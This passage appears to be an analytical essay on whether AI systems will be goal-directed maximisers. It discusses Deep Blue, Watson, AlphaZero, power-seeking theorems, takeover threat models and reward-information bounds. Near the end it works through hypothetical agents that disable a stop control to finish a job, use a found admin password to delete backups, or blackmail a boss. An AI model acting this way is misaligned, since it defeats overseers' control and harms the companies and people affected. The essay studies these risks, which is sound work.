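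Loosemore goes back to the behaviourist psychologists, who put a rat in a cage with a lever that delivered food. In their account, the reward strengthens a direct connection between the situation and the action, without the rat planning or understanding anything. Loosemore argues that this can't explain how students behave. Someone who spends years at college on very little money and later gets a good job hasn't gone to college many times before and been rewarded for it. Nor does a student who applies the right rule to an equation pick it from quintillions of possible actions because a similar choice once felt good. Behaviourists could rescue the theory only by adding mechanisms for memory and analysis. Eventually those mechanisms explained everything, and psychologists stopped mentioning reinforcement.

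Loosemore expects AI to go the same way, because he thinks the resources that RL needs grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. In his account, a hobbyist's circuit board can learn to balance a stick, and a PC can learn to fly a model helicopter, but Go and Atari games take tens of thousands of processor cores. An artificial rat that could get by in the real world would take more than all the computing power on the planet, and a cook would take a galactic cluster's worth. He offers no measurements for the upper part of this scale, and at least one entry, a computer made from every molecule in the universe to match Winnie-the-Pooh, is a joke.

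One reply is that RL is only an illustration, and the main arguments don't depend on it or on any particular architecture. Omohundro and Bostrom both start from a system that already has a goal, however it acquired that goal. Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* discusses RL, in a passage that Alex Turner criticises in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, but the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't depend on that passage. Even Karnofsky introduced his example as one challenge among several.

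Loosemore anticipated this reply. He says that if programmers write the goals, they can also write a supergoal that limits how far instrumental goals may override everything else. By his account, the AI then can't decide to acquire cosmic power before getting on with its task, and every problem in Omohundro's paper disappears. In his experience, people who hear this answer change the scenario so that the AI learns by reinforcement learning and there is no programmer to write the supergoal.

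A commenter on Loosemore's essay points out that the fix is harder than it sounds, because "power" is an abstraction that somebody has to turn into code. To limit a chess program's power, for example, a programmer would have to decide whether moving the queen or taking a piece is too powerful. The commenter adds that fixing one AI doesn't stop other people from building AIs without the fix. Loosemore's supergoal is a reasonable design aim, but calling it "almost trivial", as he does, is far too strong.

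The same commenter says Loosemore has misunderstood reinforcement learning. A simple version predicts how much reward will follow from each action, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The system could make these predictions by any method, including planning, memory or a detailed model of the world. Learning also lets Go programs rule out most moves almost at once, so they don't try moves at random until something works.

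Loosemore partly grants this when he notes that the Atari player wasn't pure RL, but his argument then depends on what RL means. He is probably right that RL can't run a mind if the term covers only the rat's link between lever and food, but his opponents don't need it to. If RL means adjusting a complicated system by a score, it can be useful even though other parts of the system contribute more, and the history of behaviourism is weak evidence about what it can achieve.

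The reply from architecture has a limitation, though. An argument that starts from the assumption that a system has a goal can't also show that systems built in a particular way will have one. Showing that requires examining how those systems work internally.

### Deep Blue

One version of the critique rests on two IBM machines. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, and Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Both were very good at their tasks, but the critique claims that neither had a goal, except implicitly in how its engineers had written its parts. The builders of both machines published accounts of how the machines worked.

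Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu describe their chess machine in *Deep Blue* (2002). It ran on 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. To choose a move, one processor listed the possible moves and replies for the first few half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player). It divided the positions these led to among the other processors, which searched a few half-moves further and passed their positions to the chess chips. The chips searched the last few half-moves and scored the positions they reached. The machine examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, and it followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks, much further than quiet ones.

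Each Deep Blue chip scored a position by adding up the values of the features it found. It could recognise about 8,000 features, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns around the king. The team set most of the values by hand, with help from grandmasters and, in a few places, automatic tuning. They also gave the machine a book of openings and tables of solved endgames.

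Deep Blue then worked backwards from the scores using the minimax rule. On its own turns it assumed the move with the highest score, and on the opponent's turns it assumed the reply that was worst for Deep Blue.

Suppose White is to move in a level position, a pawn is worth 1, a knight 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, and a rook on an open file (a column with no pawns) earns a bonus of 0.3. White has three moves worth considering. The queen can take a pawn, but a bishop can then take the queen. A rook can move to an open file, where Black can partly neutralise it. A knight can give check while also attacking a rook. Black then has to move the king, the knight takes the rook, and Black takes the knight.

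| White's move | Score after 1 half-move | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 | −8 |
| Rook to open file | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Knight gives check | 0 | 0 | +2 |

A program that looks one half-move ahead takes the pawn and loses its queen. With two half-moves, it makes the quiet rook move. With four, it finds the check, which wins a rook for a knight. The piece values stay the same, and only the depth of search changes. Deep Blue also saved work by dropping bad moves early. Once it has scored the check at +2, it can reject the pawn capture as soon as it finds one reply that wins the queen, without examining Black's other replies. This shortcut is the alpha-beta pruning that Amodei mentioned in 2013.

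So Deep Blue had an explicit goal. It represented a score, chose each move to reach the highest one, and treated checkmate as the end of the game. Some of its purposes were implicit. Nothing in the machine represented Kasparov's title or IBM's reputation, though both explain why it existed. Its style of play was also implicit, as Cummins describes, since no feature specified that it should play like a computer. But chess was the goal that mattered for its behaviour, and the engineers had written that goal down in great detail.

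The design also casts doubt on the second half of Yudkowsky's explanation, that Deep Blue was too weak to reason beyond the board. With good pruning, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 6. A Deep Blue with 1,000 times as many chips would therefore look about four half-moves further ahead, but it would still be looking at chess positions.

### Watson

*Jeopardy!* contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. A right answer earns the value of the clue, and a wrong one loses it. David Ferrucci and colleagues explain in *Building Watson* (2010) how their system dealt with a clue:

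1. It analysed the wording, mainly to work out what type of thing the answer should be.
2. It searched a large stored library for relevant text and collected up to a few hundred candidate answers.
3. It dropped the weakest candidates with quick tests.
4. It looked for evidence on each of the others, and more than 50 kinds of scorer rated that evidence.
5. A statistical model combined the ratings into a confidence for each candidate.
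6. If the highest confidence was above a threshold, Watson pressed the buzzer.

The team fitted the step 5 model to old clues with known answers, so that it gave more weight to reliable scorers. Processing a clue would have taken about two hours on one processor, but took a few seconds on over 2,500 processor cores working in parallel.

One of their examples is the clue "Chile shares its longest land border with this country". Plenty of text links Chile with Bolivia, because the two have a long-running border dispute, but the answer is Argentina. Imagine only two scorers, one for matching text and one for geography, each giving a number from 0 to 1. Let the model compute z = 2 × text + 4 × geography − 4 and turn it into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If Bolivia scores 0.8 for text and 0.1 for geography, z is −2 and the confidence is 12%. If Argentina scores 0.4 and 1, z is 0.8 and the confidence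 is 69%. With a threshold of 50%, Watson buzzes and says Argentina. (The ratings and weights here are invented, and the real model combined far more of them.)

Watson is the kind of system the critics have in mind, because none of its components had the goal of winning a quiz. One part predicted the type of answer, another compared dates or places, and a fitted formula weighed the results. Watson did generate options and pick the one with the highest score, which is a simple kind of search. But the score estimated whether an answer was correct, not what would happen if Watson gave it.

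#### A wager

The part of Watson that placed bets worked differently. Some clues, called Daily Doubles, let one contestant bet any amount up to their current score (or a fixed minimum sum, if that is larger) after seeing the category but before seeing the clue. Gerald Tesauro and colleagues describe how they handled these bets in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2013). They built simulated opponents from records of past games, had Watson's strategy play very large numbers of games against them, and trained a neural network to estimate Watson's chance of winning from any state of the game. For a bet b, with a current score of S and a probability p of answering correctly, Watson could then calculate

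p × V(S + b) + (1 − p) × V(S − b)

where V is the network's estimate of the chance of winning with that score.

Suppose Watson has $10,000 and a 70% chance of being right. The values of V below are made up.

| Bet | Chance of winning if right | If wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.609 |
| $5,000 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.658 |
| $10,000 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.642 |

Of these three bets, $5,000 is the best. A program that maximised its expected money would bet everything, because at 70% each dollar it bets gains 40 cents on average. Watson instead compared its chances of winning the game, and gaining the last few thousand dollars would raise that chance less than losing them would lower it. If p fell to 50%, the overall chances of winning for the three bets would be 0.595, 0.59 and 0.51, and the smallest bet would be best.

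Watson's strategy component is a textbook example of an explicit optimiser. It lists actions, predicts the result of each and compares them by expected utility, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. It also helped to set the buzzer threshold near the end of a game, so it could influence when the rest of the system answered.

But Tesauro and colleagues limited how freely Watson could maximise, by subtracting a penalty from bets that made the outcome more volatile and capping how much a single bet could damage its chances. They accepted slightly lower estimated performance because their estimates might be wrong. This is a small example of engineers restraining a maximiser for ordinary engineering reasons rather than because of a theory of AI risk.

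Watson's best-known mistake shows both parts at work. At the end of the first televised game, in the category "U.S. Cities", it answered "Toronto". It had learned from old clues that category names are only weak evidence about the answer. It bet $947 of the more than $36,000 it had, because it was far ahead and a larger bet could hardly have improved its chances of winning.

### Judging the two machines by the four claims

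| | Product of optimisation | Searches while running | Scores outcomes beyond its task | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Yes, by its engineers | Yes, through chess positions | No | Only within a game |
| Watson answering | Yes, by its engineers and by fitting to old clues | In a simple sense, by ranking candidates | No | No |
| Watson betting | Yes, by its engineers and by simulated games | Yes, through possible bets | No | Only within a game, and with limits |

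The third column contains the critics' best evidence. Both machines outperformed the best humans at a difficult task, and neither had any tendency to protect itself or acquire resources. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, Deep Blue had no model of the world and no way to act outside the game, simply because IBM had decided to build a machine that knew only about chess.

The examples don't support the claim that engineers leave goals implicit. Deep Blue chose every move outside its opening book and endgame tables by searching for a high score. Watson's team found that it did better in simulated games when they replaced its rules of thumb for betting with estimates of its chance of winning. The team used a pipeline to recognise correct answers and an optimiser to choose actions with consequences, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would predict. If much of the economic value of future AI lies in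 choosing actions, the same engineering habits could lead to more optimisers.

IBM also picked tasks with fixed rules and a short list of legal actions. Engineers can write down everything a chess program may do, but not everything a system may do when it has to run a company's computer network. So we can't infer from either machine what people will build for tasks that involve the wider world. Deep Blue and Watson are good counterexamples to the claim that every capable AI will seek power, but few careful defenders of the risk argument make that claim about game-playing programs.

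### When learned parts replace written ones

DeepMind's AlphaZero removed most of the hand-written chess knowledge. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018), David Silver and colleagues replaced the thousands of features with one neural network. The network receives a position and returns a probability for each legal move and a prediction v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A search uses these outputs to choose which sequences of moves to examine. It favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to high values of v, or that it has seldom tried.

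AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, running 800 simulated lines for each move. After a game ends with result z, the training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here p(a) is the probability that the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of the search that went to it. If the network predicted 0.2 and the game was a win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training moves the prediction up. The second term moves the network's first guesses towards the moves that the search preferred. Better guesses improve the search, which then gives the network something better to imitate.

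After nine hours and 44 million games of training, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading traditional chess program, winning 155 and losing 6. AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

AlphaZero is a difficult case for the critique because it is closer to the textbook model than Deep Blue is. Its designers supplied the rules and the reward, and reinforcement learning produced almost everything else. Its purpose is also more explicit than Deep Blue's, because it predicts wins directly instead of relying on a long list of features that tend to accompany them. Loosemore could correctly reply that chess is still a narrow task and that much of AlphaZero's performance comes from a search algorithm that people wrote.

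Judged by the four claims, however, AlphaZero comes out the same as Deep Blue. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that it is odd to describe a trained chess program as "trying to win". After training, the program receives no reward for winning. It doesn't set traps for weaker players, look for more games to win or object when an opponent makes an illegal move. The essay argues that deeper networks or longer training wouldn't change this, because training never rewarded such things. This is a convincing argument that the program has no goals beyond the board. But a program that searches is goal-directed on the board, because it compares futures by their expected result and looks for another route to a win if its opponent blocks one.

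When a system learns its features, its engineers no longer know what each part is for. Campbell and his colleagues could explain the purpose of each of Deep Blue's features, but nobody wrote a list of features for AlphaZero's network. This hardly matters for a chess program, because the rules still determine what it can do, but it matters more for a system with a wide range of actions. Yudkowsky said in the 2013 conversation that AI researchers first look for algorithms that work and only then try to make them understandable, and that they use the effective ones anyway if this proves hard. Steinhardt thought researchers looked for effective algorithms and tried to understand them at the same time. Yudkowsky also thought neural networks had fallen out of favour, and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". The success of neural networks has made Yudkowsky's description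 of how researchers work look more accurate than his view of the field at the time.

Language models change the third column as well. Pretraining covers text about almost everything, including servers, bank accounts and people who switch machines off. The model can therefore represent facts that Deep Blue could not, and nobody decided feature by feature which ones to include. A model that can represent a fact need not score outcomes by it. For example, it can describe a bank robbery in detail without comparing robberies with other ways of finishing a task. But the simplest reason for calling Deep Blue safe, that it could not represent such facts, does not apply to language models.

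Developers still build systems from parts, putting a language model inside a program that gives it tools, asks people to approve certain actions, keeps records and stops it after a set time. An engineer can inspect these parts much as Steinhardt imagined when he proposed wrapping an algorithm in a stop signal. But most of the competence is now in one learned component, and the way engineers assemble the rest reveals little about how that component chooses. Turner's version of the critique fits this situation better. He doubts that scaling up pretraining and adding a little RL from human feedback would produce a scheming AI, and he sets aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. His doubt is about what a particular kind of training produces, so the example of Deep Blue can neither confirm nor refute it.

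## The view that goals come in degrees, and what the risk arguments need

Some people expect future AI systems to fall somewhere between a machine that maximises one objective and a collection of parts with no goal at all. These systems would pursue goals persistently in some situations and hardly at all in others. People who hold this view ask how goal-directed an AI would have to be to be dangerous. Grace developed a version of this view in her 2022 list of gaps in the case for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term potential.

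### Useful systems and dangerous ones

People usually give three reasons to expect goal-directed AI. Customers would pay for it, training may produce it by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace points out that these reasons may favour different properties. Customers want a system that can take an objective and work out the steps itself. But most goals become dangerous only in a system that takes every effective opportunity to advance them, because it competes with everyone else for resources. She imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would please both, but the two would compete for energy if there wasn't enough for both projects.

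Grace's range of devices that keep a room at 68 degrees, from a thermostat to the owner of a mining empire, shows that a device can be much more dangerous without being much more useful. A thermostat that also controls the windows is better than a plain one, but few householders would pay extra for a device that runs a mining empire to heat the room. Grace adds that the devices may not fall on a single scale, since a system could judge its options very consistently and still have no tendency to rewrite itself.

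She calls a system a "weak pseudo-agent" if it makes some outcome much more likely while behaving even less like a maximiser than people do. One example is her household robot made of if–then reflexes. None of these reflexes leads it to think about improving itself, so nothing pushes it to become more consistent. She thinks a similar system could run someone's social media.

Weak pseudo-agents might also sell better than maximisers. If maximisers are as hard to use safely as the risk arguments imply, they should cause small unpleasant surprises as well as large ones, and buyers will avoid them. Grace therefore expects the most profitable level of goal-directedness to be well below the maximum. She thinks it would still be higher than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

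Even if something pushes AI towards maximising, the push has a finite strength, and danger begins at some level of goal-directedness. A rock is below that level and a perfect maximiser is presumably above it, but nobody has measured where it lies or how fast a given system would approach it. A system that tries to become more consistent may also fail. Grace describes a creature that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that oranges sometimes seem better than pears and sometimes worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular.

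Seizing control also has to be worth the effort. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. Grace wants some good romance, but taking over the universe would be an absurdly laborious way to get it. She thinks an AI trying to increase Amazon's market share might never find that murdering everyone was its best next step.

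### How well her objections hold up

Weak pseudo-agents look less promising as tasks get harder. Reflexes and a little planning may be enough to drive a car across town. But nobody knows how to prevent all disease, so a system that reliably did it would have to find methods that nobody had written down, and Grace doesn't expect a weak pseudo-agent to do that. Competition also makes tasks harder, as when a party tries to win an election against an opponent that has a powerful AI placing its advertisements.

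This is a good reason to think that people will want more than weak pseudo-agents. It doesn't follow that a system able to find new solutions in biochemistry will also look for new ways to get around its supervisors. Whether it will depends on how far abilities carry over from one field to another, which is the question behind Yudkowsky's example of red and blue cars.

Short-term goals offer little protection if takeover is quick. If an AI could gain control within a year, a goal due in three years might give it a reason to try. Carlsmith's *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) gives three conditions for serious concern. The AI must be able to plan and act, it must care about results over a long period, and seeking power must be its most rational choice. He expects the first two to arise by default, but the third depends on how easy takeover would be and how well people control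 AI. Grace's remark about expense bears on this third condition, and it could stop being true as AI becomes more powerful.

Grace also tests the whole argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do far more than any individual. The argument would imply that corporations will take control of the future from humans. In fact, they cause serious problems that people mostly manage to contain.

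Corporations, unlike AI systems, consist of people. Employees refuse orders, leak documents and resign, and they become harder to coordinate as a company grows. An AI could run thousands of copies of itself without these difficulties. Grace anticipates this objection and says that the original argument should then mention such differences. She is right, but adding them changes the argument, because the danger then comes from goals combined with a very large advantage in power. The comparison with corporations is also less reassuring about slower harms, since AI systems that never broke a law could end up running an economy that people legally owned but could no longer control.

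Grace's own conclusion is moderate. She finds existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

### What a maximiser with unknown goals would do

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what one could predict about an AI if it were a maximiser but nobody knew its goal. Others had tried to prove that such agents seek power. Thorstad criticises these proofs in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agrees that they assume too much about the agent's goals or its surroundings, and he tries to assume less.

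In Tarsney's framework, an agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. A lottery gives each outcome a probability, and each of the agent's strategies produces a lottery. The agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another, rules out no range of utilities, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything.

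Suppose outcomes A, B and C have probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% if someone switches an agent off. If the agent stays on, it can do nothing and leave these probabilities unchanged, or it can act and change them to 60%, 20% and 20%. An agent that wants only A has a 60% chance of getting it by staying on, instead of 20%. An agent that wants only B or only C does equally well either way. Staying on never makes an agent worse off and makes some agents better off, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it.

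Tarsney proves that this holds whenever one situation offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more. He also proves a stronger result for situations that widen the agent's choice in every direction. If the agent in the example could raise the probability of any outcome at the expense of the other two, it would choose to stay on unless it was indifferent among the three outcomes. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to do so.

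The mathematics is fairly elementary, as Tarsney admits, but it applies to several of the goals on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes an option. Money and computing power help with many ends, but treating them as useful for every end requires more idealised assumptions.

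Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and there the results run out. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any outcome it likes, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The better choice depends on what the agent wants:

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
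|---|---|---|
| Values every outcome at 1 except one, which it values at 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. The proof uses the difference between an agent that is easy to please, which wants protection from the worst outcome, and one that is hard to please, which wants a better chance of the best.

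His results are more informative about an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would find that chance tempting. In a world with many competing powers, where ambition is risky and requires an agent to give up other things it might value, the results may predict very little.

Tarsney states other limits. He mostly doesn't calculate how much more likely an agent is to choose power, and he doesn't consider agents that dislike seeking power in itself. He also doesn't show that an agent would want to take power away from others, since several agents can have absolute power at once. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the pizza. Finally, he offers no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random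 goals.

Tarsney's results assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that its preferences stay fixed. He calls this a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of the usual argument that optimisation will make it true. His results therefore don't apply directly to Grace's weak pseudo-agents. But in the example with A, B and C, the agent that wants A only needs to compare being on with being off and choose whichever gives A the better chance, which a much more limited system could do.

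### Whether a real system can maximise utility

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the maximiser is impossible and that the danger therefore disappears. He says that to maximise utility strictly, a system would have to evaluate every course of action, and there are far too many for any physical computer to examine. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A 500-word answer that draws on a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

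Living things cope by ignoring almost everything. Evolution gave them what Heylighen, following the psychologist Donald Campbell, calls vicarious selectors, which reject bad actions before they can kill. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. An organism has many selectors, and they never add up to a single score. In his view, language models get a comparable filter from human writing and absorb human values along with it. So he thinks a system flexible enough to deal with the real world couldn't also single-mindedly pursue one goal. On this view, a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

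He is right that nobody can build a perfect maximiser. Grace agrees, but concludes only that real systems approximate one to different degrees, and she finds humans already alarmingly close.

Heylighen's own example, chess, shows why the rest of his argument doesn't follow. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. AlphaZero's network, trained only by self-play, filters moves for relevance and serves a single objective. Heylighen accepts that problem-solvers avoid exhaustive search by using rules of thumb, or by moving step by step towards whatever looks better. He could reply that chess is a closed world, and that only human writing supplies a filter broad enough for the open world. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people will train AI, and it doesn't follow from the impossibility of exhaustive search.

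Heylighen also ridicules the goal of eliminating obstacles, arguing that an AI would have to list endless things that might interfere with making paperclips, such as termites, sunspots and nesting birds. But an agent can deal with obstacles as it meets them, and unpredictability makes general-purpose resources more useful. People keep savings because they can't list everything that might go wrong.

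He is also too confident in human writing. He thinks the texts are highly unlikely to contain criminal plans, but crime novels and court reports contain them. He also describes an assistant that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He trusts guardrails, the training that teaches a model to refuse unethical requests or steps, to prevent anything so obvious. But this assistant arrived at a harmful means to an end somebody gave it without being a maximiser.

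### Takeover

A takeover doesn't strictly require a maximiser, since human beings have seized countries without being maximisers. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), states its argument for AI systems that are sufficiently powerful and agentic. It first estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a later note raised the estimate to more than 10%. To take over, an agent that isn't a maximiser still has to search and to care about outcomes beyond its task. It also needs a realistic chance of success and a goal large and lasting enough to justify the attempt. A powerful maximiser would need the same chance of success, but almost any goal could give it a reason to take over.

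### Resisting interruption to finish a task

Suppose a company has an AI agent move its records to new servers overnight. The agent gives a finished job a score of 1 and an unfinished one 0. There is a small chance that an engineer will stop it, so it has a 90% chance of finishing if it leaves the stop control alone and a 98% chance if it disables the control. If training has given the agent an aversion to tampering that takes 0.2 off the score, disabling the control has an expected score of 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78. Leaving the control alone has an expected score of 0.9, so the agent does that.

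Then the engineer says she will stop the job at midnight. The chance of finishing with the control in place falls to 5%. Disabling it still scores 0.78, so the agent now disables it. Its aversion to disabling the control was strong enough on every ordinary night, but not when somebody needed the control to work.

This agent compares two options and stops for good once it has moved the records, so it isn't a maximiser. It needs no ambitions beyond its task, only an understanding that an event outside the task, the engineer pressing a button, affects whether it finishes. OpenAI's o1 showed some of this flexibility when it restarted the missing test machine, though a fault, not a person, had stopped that machine.

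If training had rewarded an agent for working around interruptions, the agent might resist them in familiar ways without searching, but inventing a new way to resist would require search.

### Exceeding authority through carelessness

An agent that has to free some disk space might find an administrator's password in a log file, use it, and delete the company's only backup. It could do this without comparing other plans or caring what happens afterwards. A habit of using whatever access is available would be enough. So this route to harm doesn't depend on any of the disputed claims, and requires only a system that can act and has more access than it can handle safely.

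Hägele and colleagues give some reason to expect erratic failures of this general kind. They divide a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which isn't. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 14, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

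They used versions of this calculation to test Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, this share was smaller for larger models on easy questions, but it tended to rise with model size on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Averaging many answers reduces variance, but an agent can't average over actions that can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

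Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their measure compares separate attempts, so it can't distinguish confusion from a coherent plan that appears only occasionally. If a model carefully pursued a harmful end in one attempt out of a hundred, that would add to the variance, while a careless habit that appeared every time would count as bias. The researchers believe that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that bias would dominate wherever developers had trained a model on the wrong objective.

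### Which arguments depend on the maximiser

Optimisation produces every trained system, so the table leaves out that claim.

| Route to harm | Needs search while running | Needs scoring of outcomes beyond the task | Needs a maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover from almost any goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover from a large, lasting goal | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resisting interruption to finish a task | For new methods | Only where they affect the task | No |
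| Exceeding authority through carelessness | No | No | No |

If AI systems turn out not to be maximisers, we can't infer from their abilities alone that they will try to take over. Bostrom's warning that even a goal of 32 paperclips could lead to endless expansion would then fail, and Tarsney's results would no longer apply directly. Anyone who still predicts a takeover has to explain why some AI would have both a goal that makes a takeover worthwhile and a good chance of succeeding. That is a harder case to make, but Grace's objections don't rule it out.

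The dangers from interrupted and careless agents remain, but people can do more about them than about the danger from a powerful maximiser. Small tasks, short deadlines and few permissions reduce what an agent with a limited task can gain by resisting. These limits restrain a careless agent even better, because it isn't looking for a way round them. They give no lasting protection against a powerful maximiser, which has a reason to get round them all.

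## How much information a reward signal carries

Anyone who predicts that an AI will have a goal worth seizing power for has to explain where the goal comes from. Many risk scenarios answer that reinforcement learning puts it there. One argument against them tries to measure how much a reward can put into a system at all:

1. A reward records only how well an episode went, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task.
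2. A program or a demonstration specifies what to do at every step.
3. A capable system needs far more information than any practical number of rewards can supply.
4. People will therefore build capable systems mostly by writing them or by teaching them from examples.
5. Reward adds too little on top of this to fix the system's character.

If the argument works, it strengthens Loosemore's complaint in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, because his opponents can't rely on RL to supply a goal if reward can't carry one. But the argument is only about abilities until step 5, which makes a claim about goals.

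### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An answer that was nearly certain beforehand gives less. An event with probability p gives log₂(1/p) bits when it happens, so a success with a one-in-eight chance gives 3 bits.

If a reward can take k different values, the information a learner gets from it can't exceed, on average, the learner's uncertainty about which value will come up. That uncertainty is greatest when all k values are equally likely, and it then equals log₂(k) bits. So one episode's reward can supply at most log₂(k) bits on average. For example, a teacher who marks an essay from 0 to 100 gives one of 101 marks, which carries at most 6.7 bits on average.

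Many rewards for language models are simply pass or fail, because a maths answer is right or wrong and a piece of code passes its tests or doesn't. Let p be the chance of success, given everything the learner knows before the attempt. A success gives log₂(1/p) bits and happens with probability p. A failure gives log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits and happens with probability 1 − p. The average is

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

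By comparison, a 1,000-token demonstration of what the system should do contains about 2,000 bits if each token (a word or part of one) carries 2 bits. A 100-kilobyte program contains at most 800,000 bits.

| Success rate | Most information per episode | Episodes to match the demonstration | Episodes to match the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 2,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 4,300 | 1.7 million |
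| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 25,000 | 9.9 million |
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 175,000 | 70 million |

In the last row, a success carries almost 10 bits, but the learner gets about 999 failures for each success, and each failure carries only about 1/700 of a bit.

The figures for the demonstration and the program are upper limits too. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab about efficient ways to retrain models, estimates that typical training text carries around 1 bit per token, which would halve the first figure. Much of that information is useless to the learner, since two good solutions to the same equation can differ in every sentence. A correct answer is still at least as informative as a verdict on a guess, because anyone who has the answer can work out the verdict.

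*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, tested the comparison with 60 small training runs on the task of memorising a random number between 1 and N. If N is 1,000, a learner who sees the number needs one episode. A learner who hears only "right" or "wrong" needs about 500 guesses on average, while one who hears "too high" or "too low" needs about 10, because each guess can halve the remaining numbers. These two kinds of feedback are about equally simple, so the way the learner chooses its questions matters a great deal. The post reports that the theory held, but a random number is the ideal case for the theory because nothing the learner already knows can help.

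Thinking Machines Lab derives the same kind of limit for policy-gradient methods, a family of RL algorithms common in language-model training. The model makes an attempt. The algorithm works out which change to the model's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) would make that attempt more likely, and multiplies this change by the advantage, a number for how much better than usual the attempt went:

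update = (change that makes this attempt more likely) × (advantage)

The model produced the attempt itself, so only the advantage, not the first factor, carries new information about what the developers reward. If the advantage can take B values, an update carries at most log₂(B) bits about the developers' reward rule, however large the model is.

### What the bound misses

AlphaZero is a useful test because it learned almost all its skill from reward and self-play. Each of its 44 million chess training games could end in a win, a draw or a loss, so each result carried at most log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. Together the results carried at most 70 million bits, or 8.7 megabytes. That limit is about 87 times the size of the 100-kilobyte program. Self-play also kept the results informative, because AlphaZero always faced an equal opponent and the result was seldom certain in advance.

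A deeper problem with this calculation is that the rules of chess and the moves of a finished game are enough to work out who won. AlphaZero had both, so on a strict count its 44 million rewards gave it zero bits of new information, yet it went from random moves to beating Stockfish.

The rules determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. AlphaZero's searches did part of that computation. If a game lasts 100 half-moves, its network had 4.4 billion searched positions to learn from, as well as the games' results. A bound on information doesn't limit how much skill a system can gain by working out the consequences of what it has already been given.

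The same is true of mathematics, where the axioms settle whether a proof is valid, and of much programming, where the computer can run the code. It is less true of medicine, where calculation from known rules can't show whether an untested drug damages the liver, so somebody has to give it to patients to find out.

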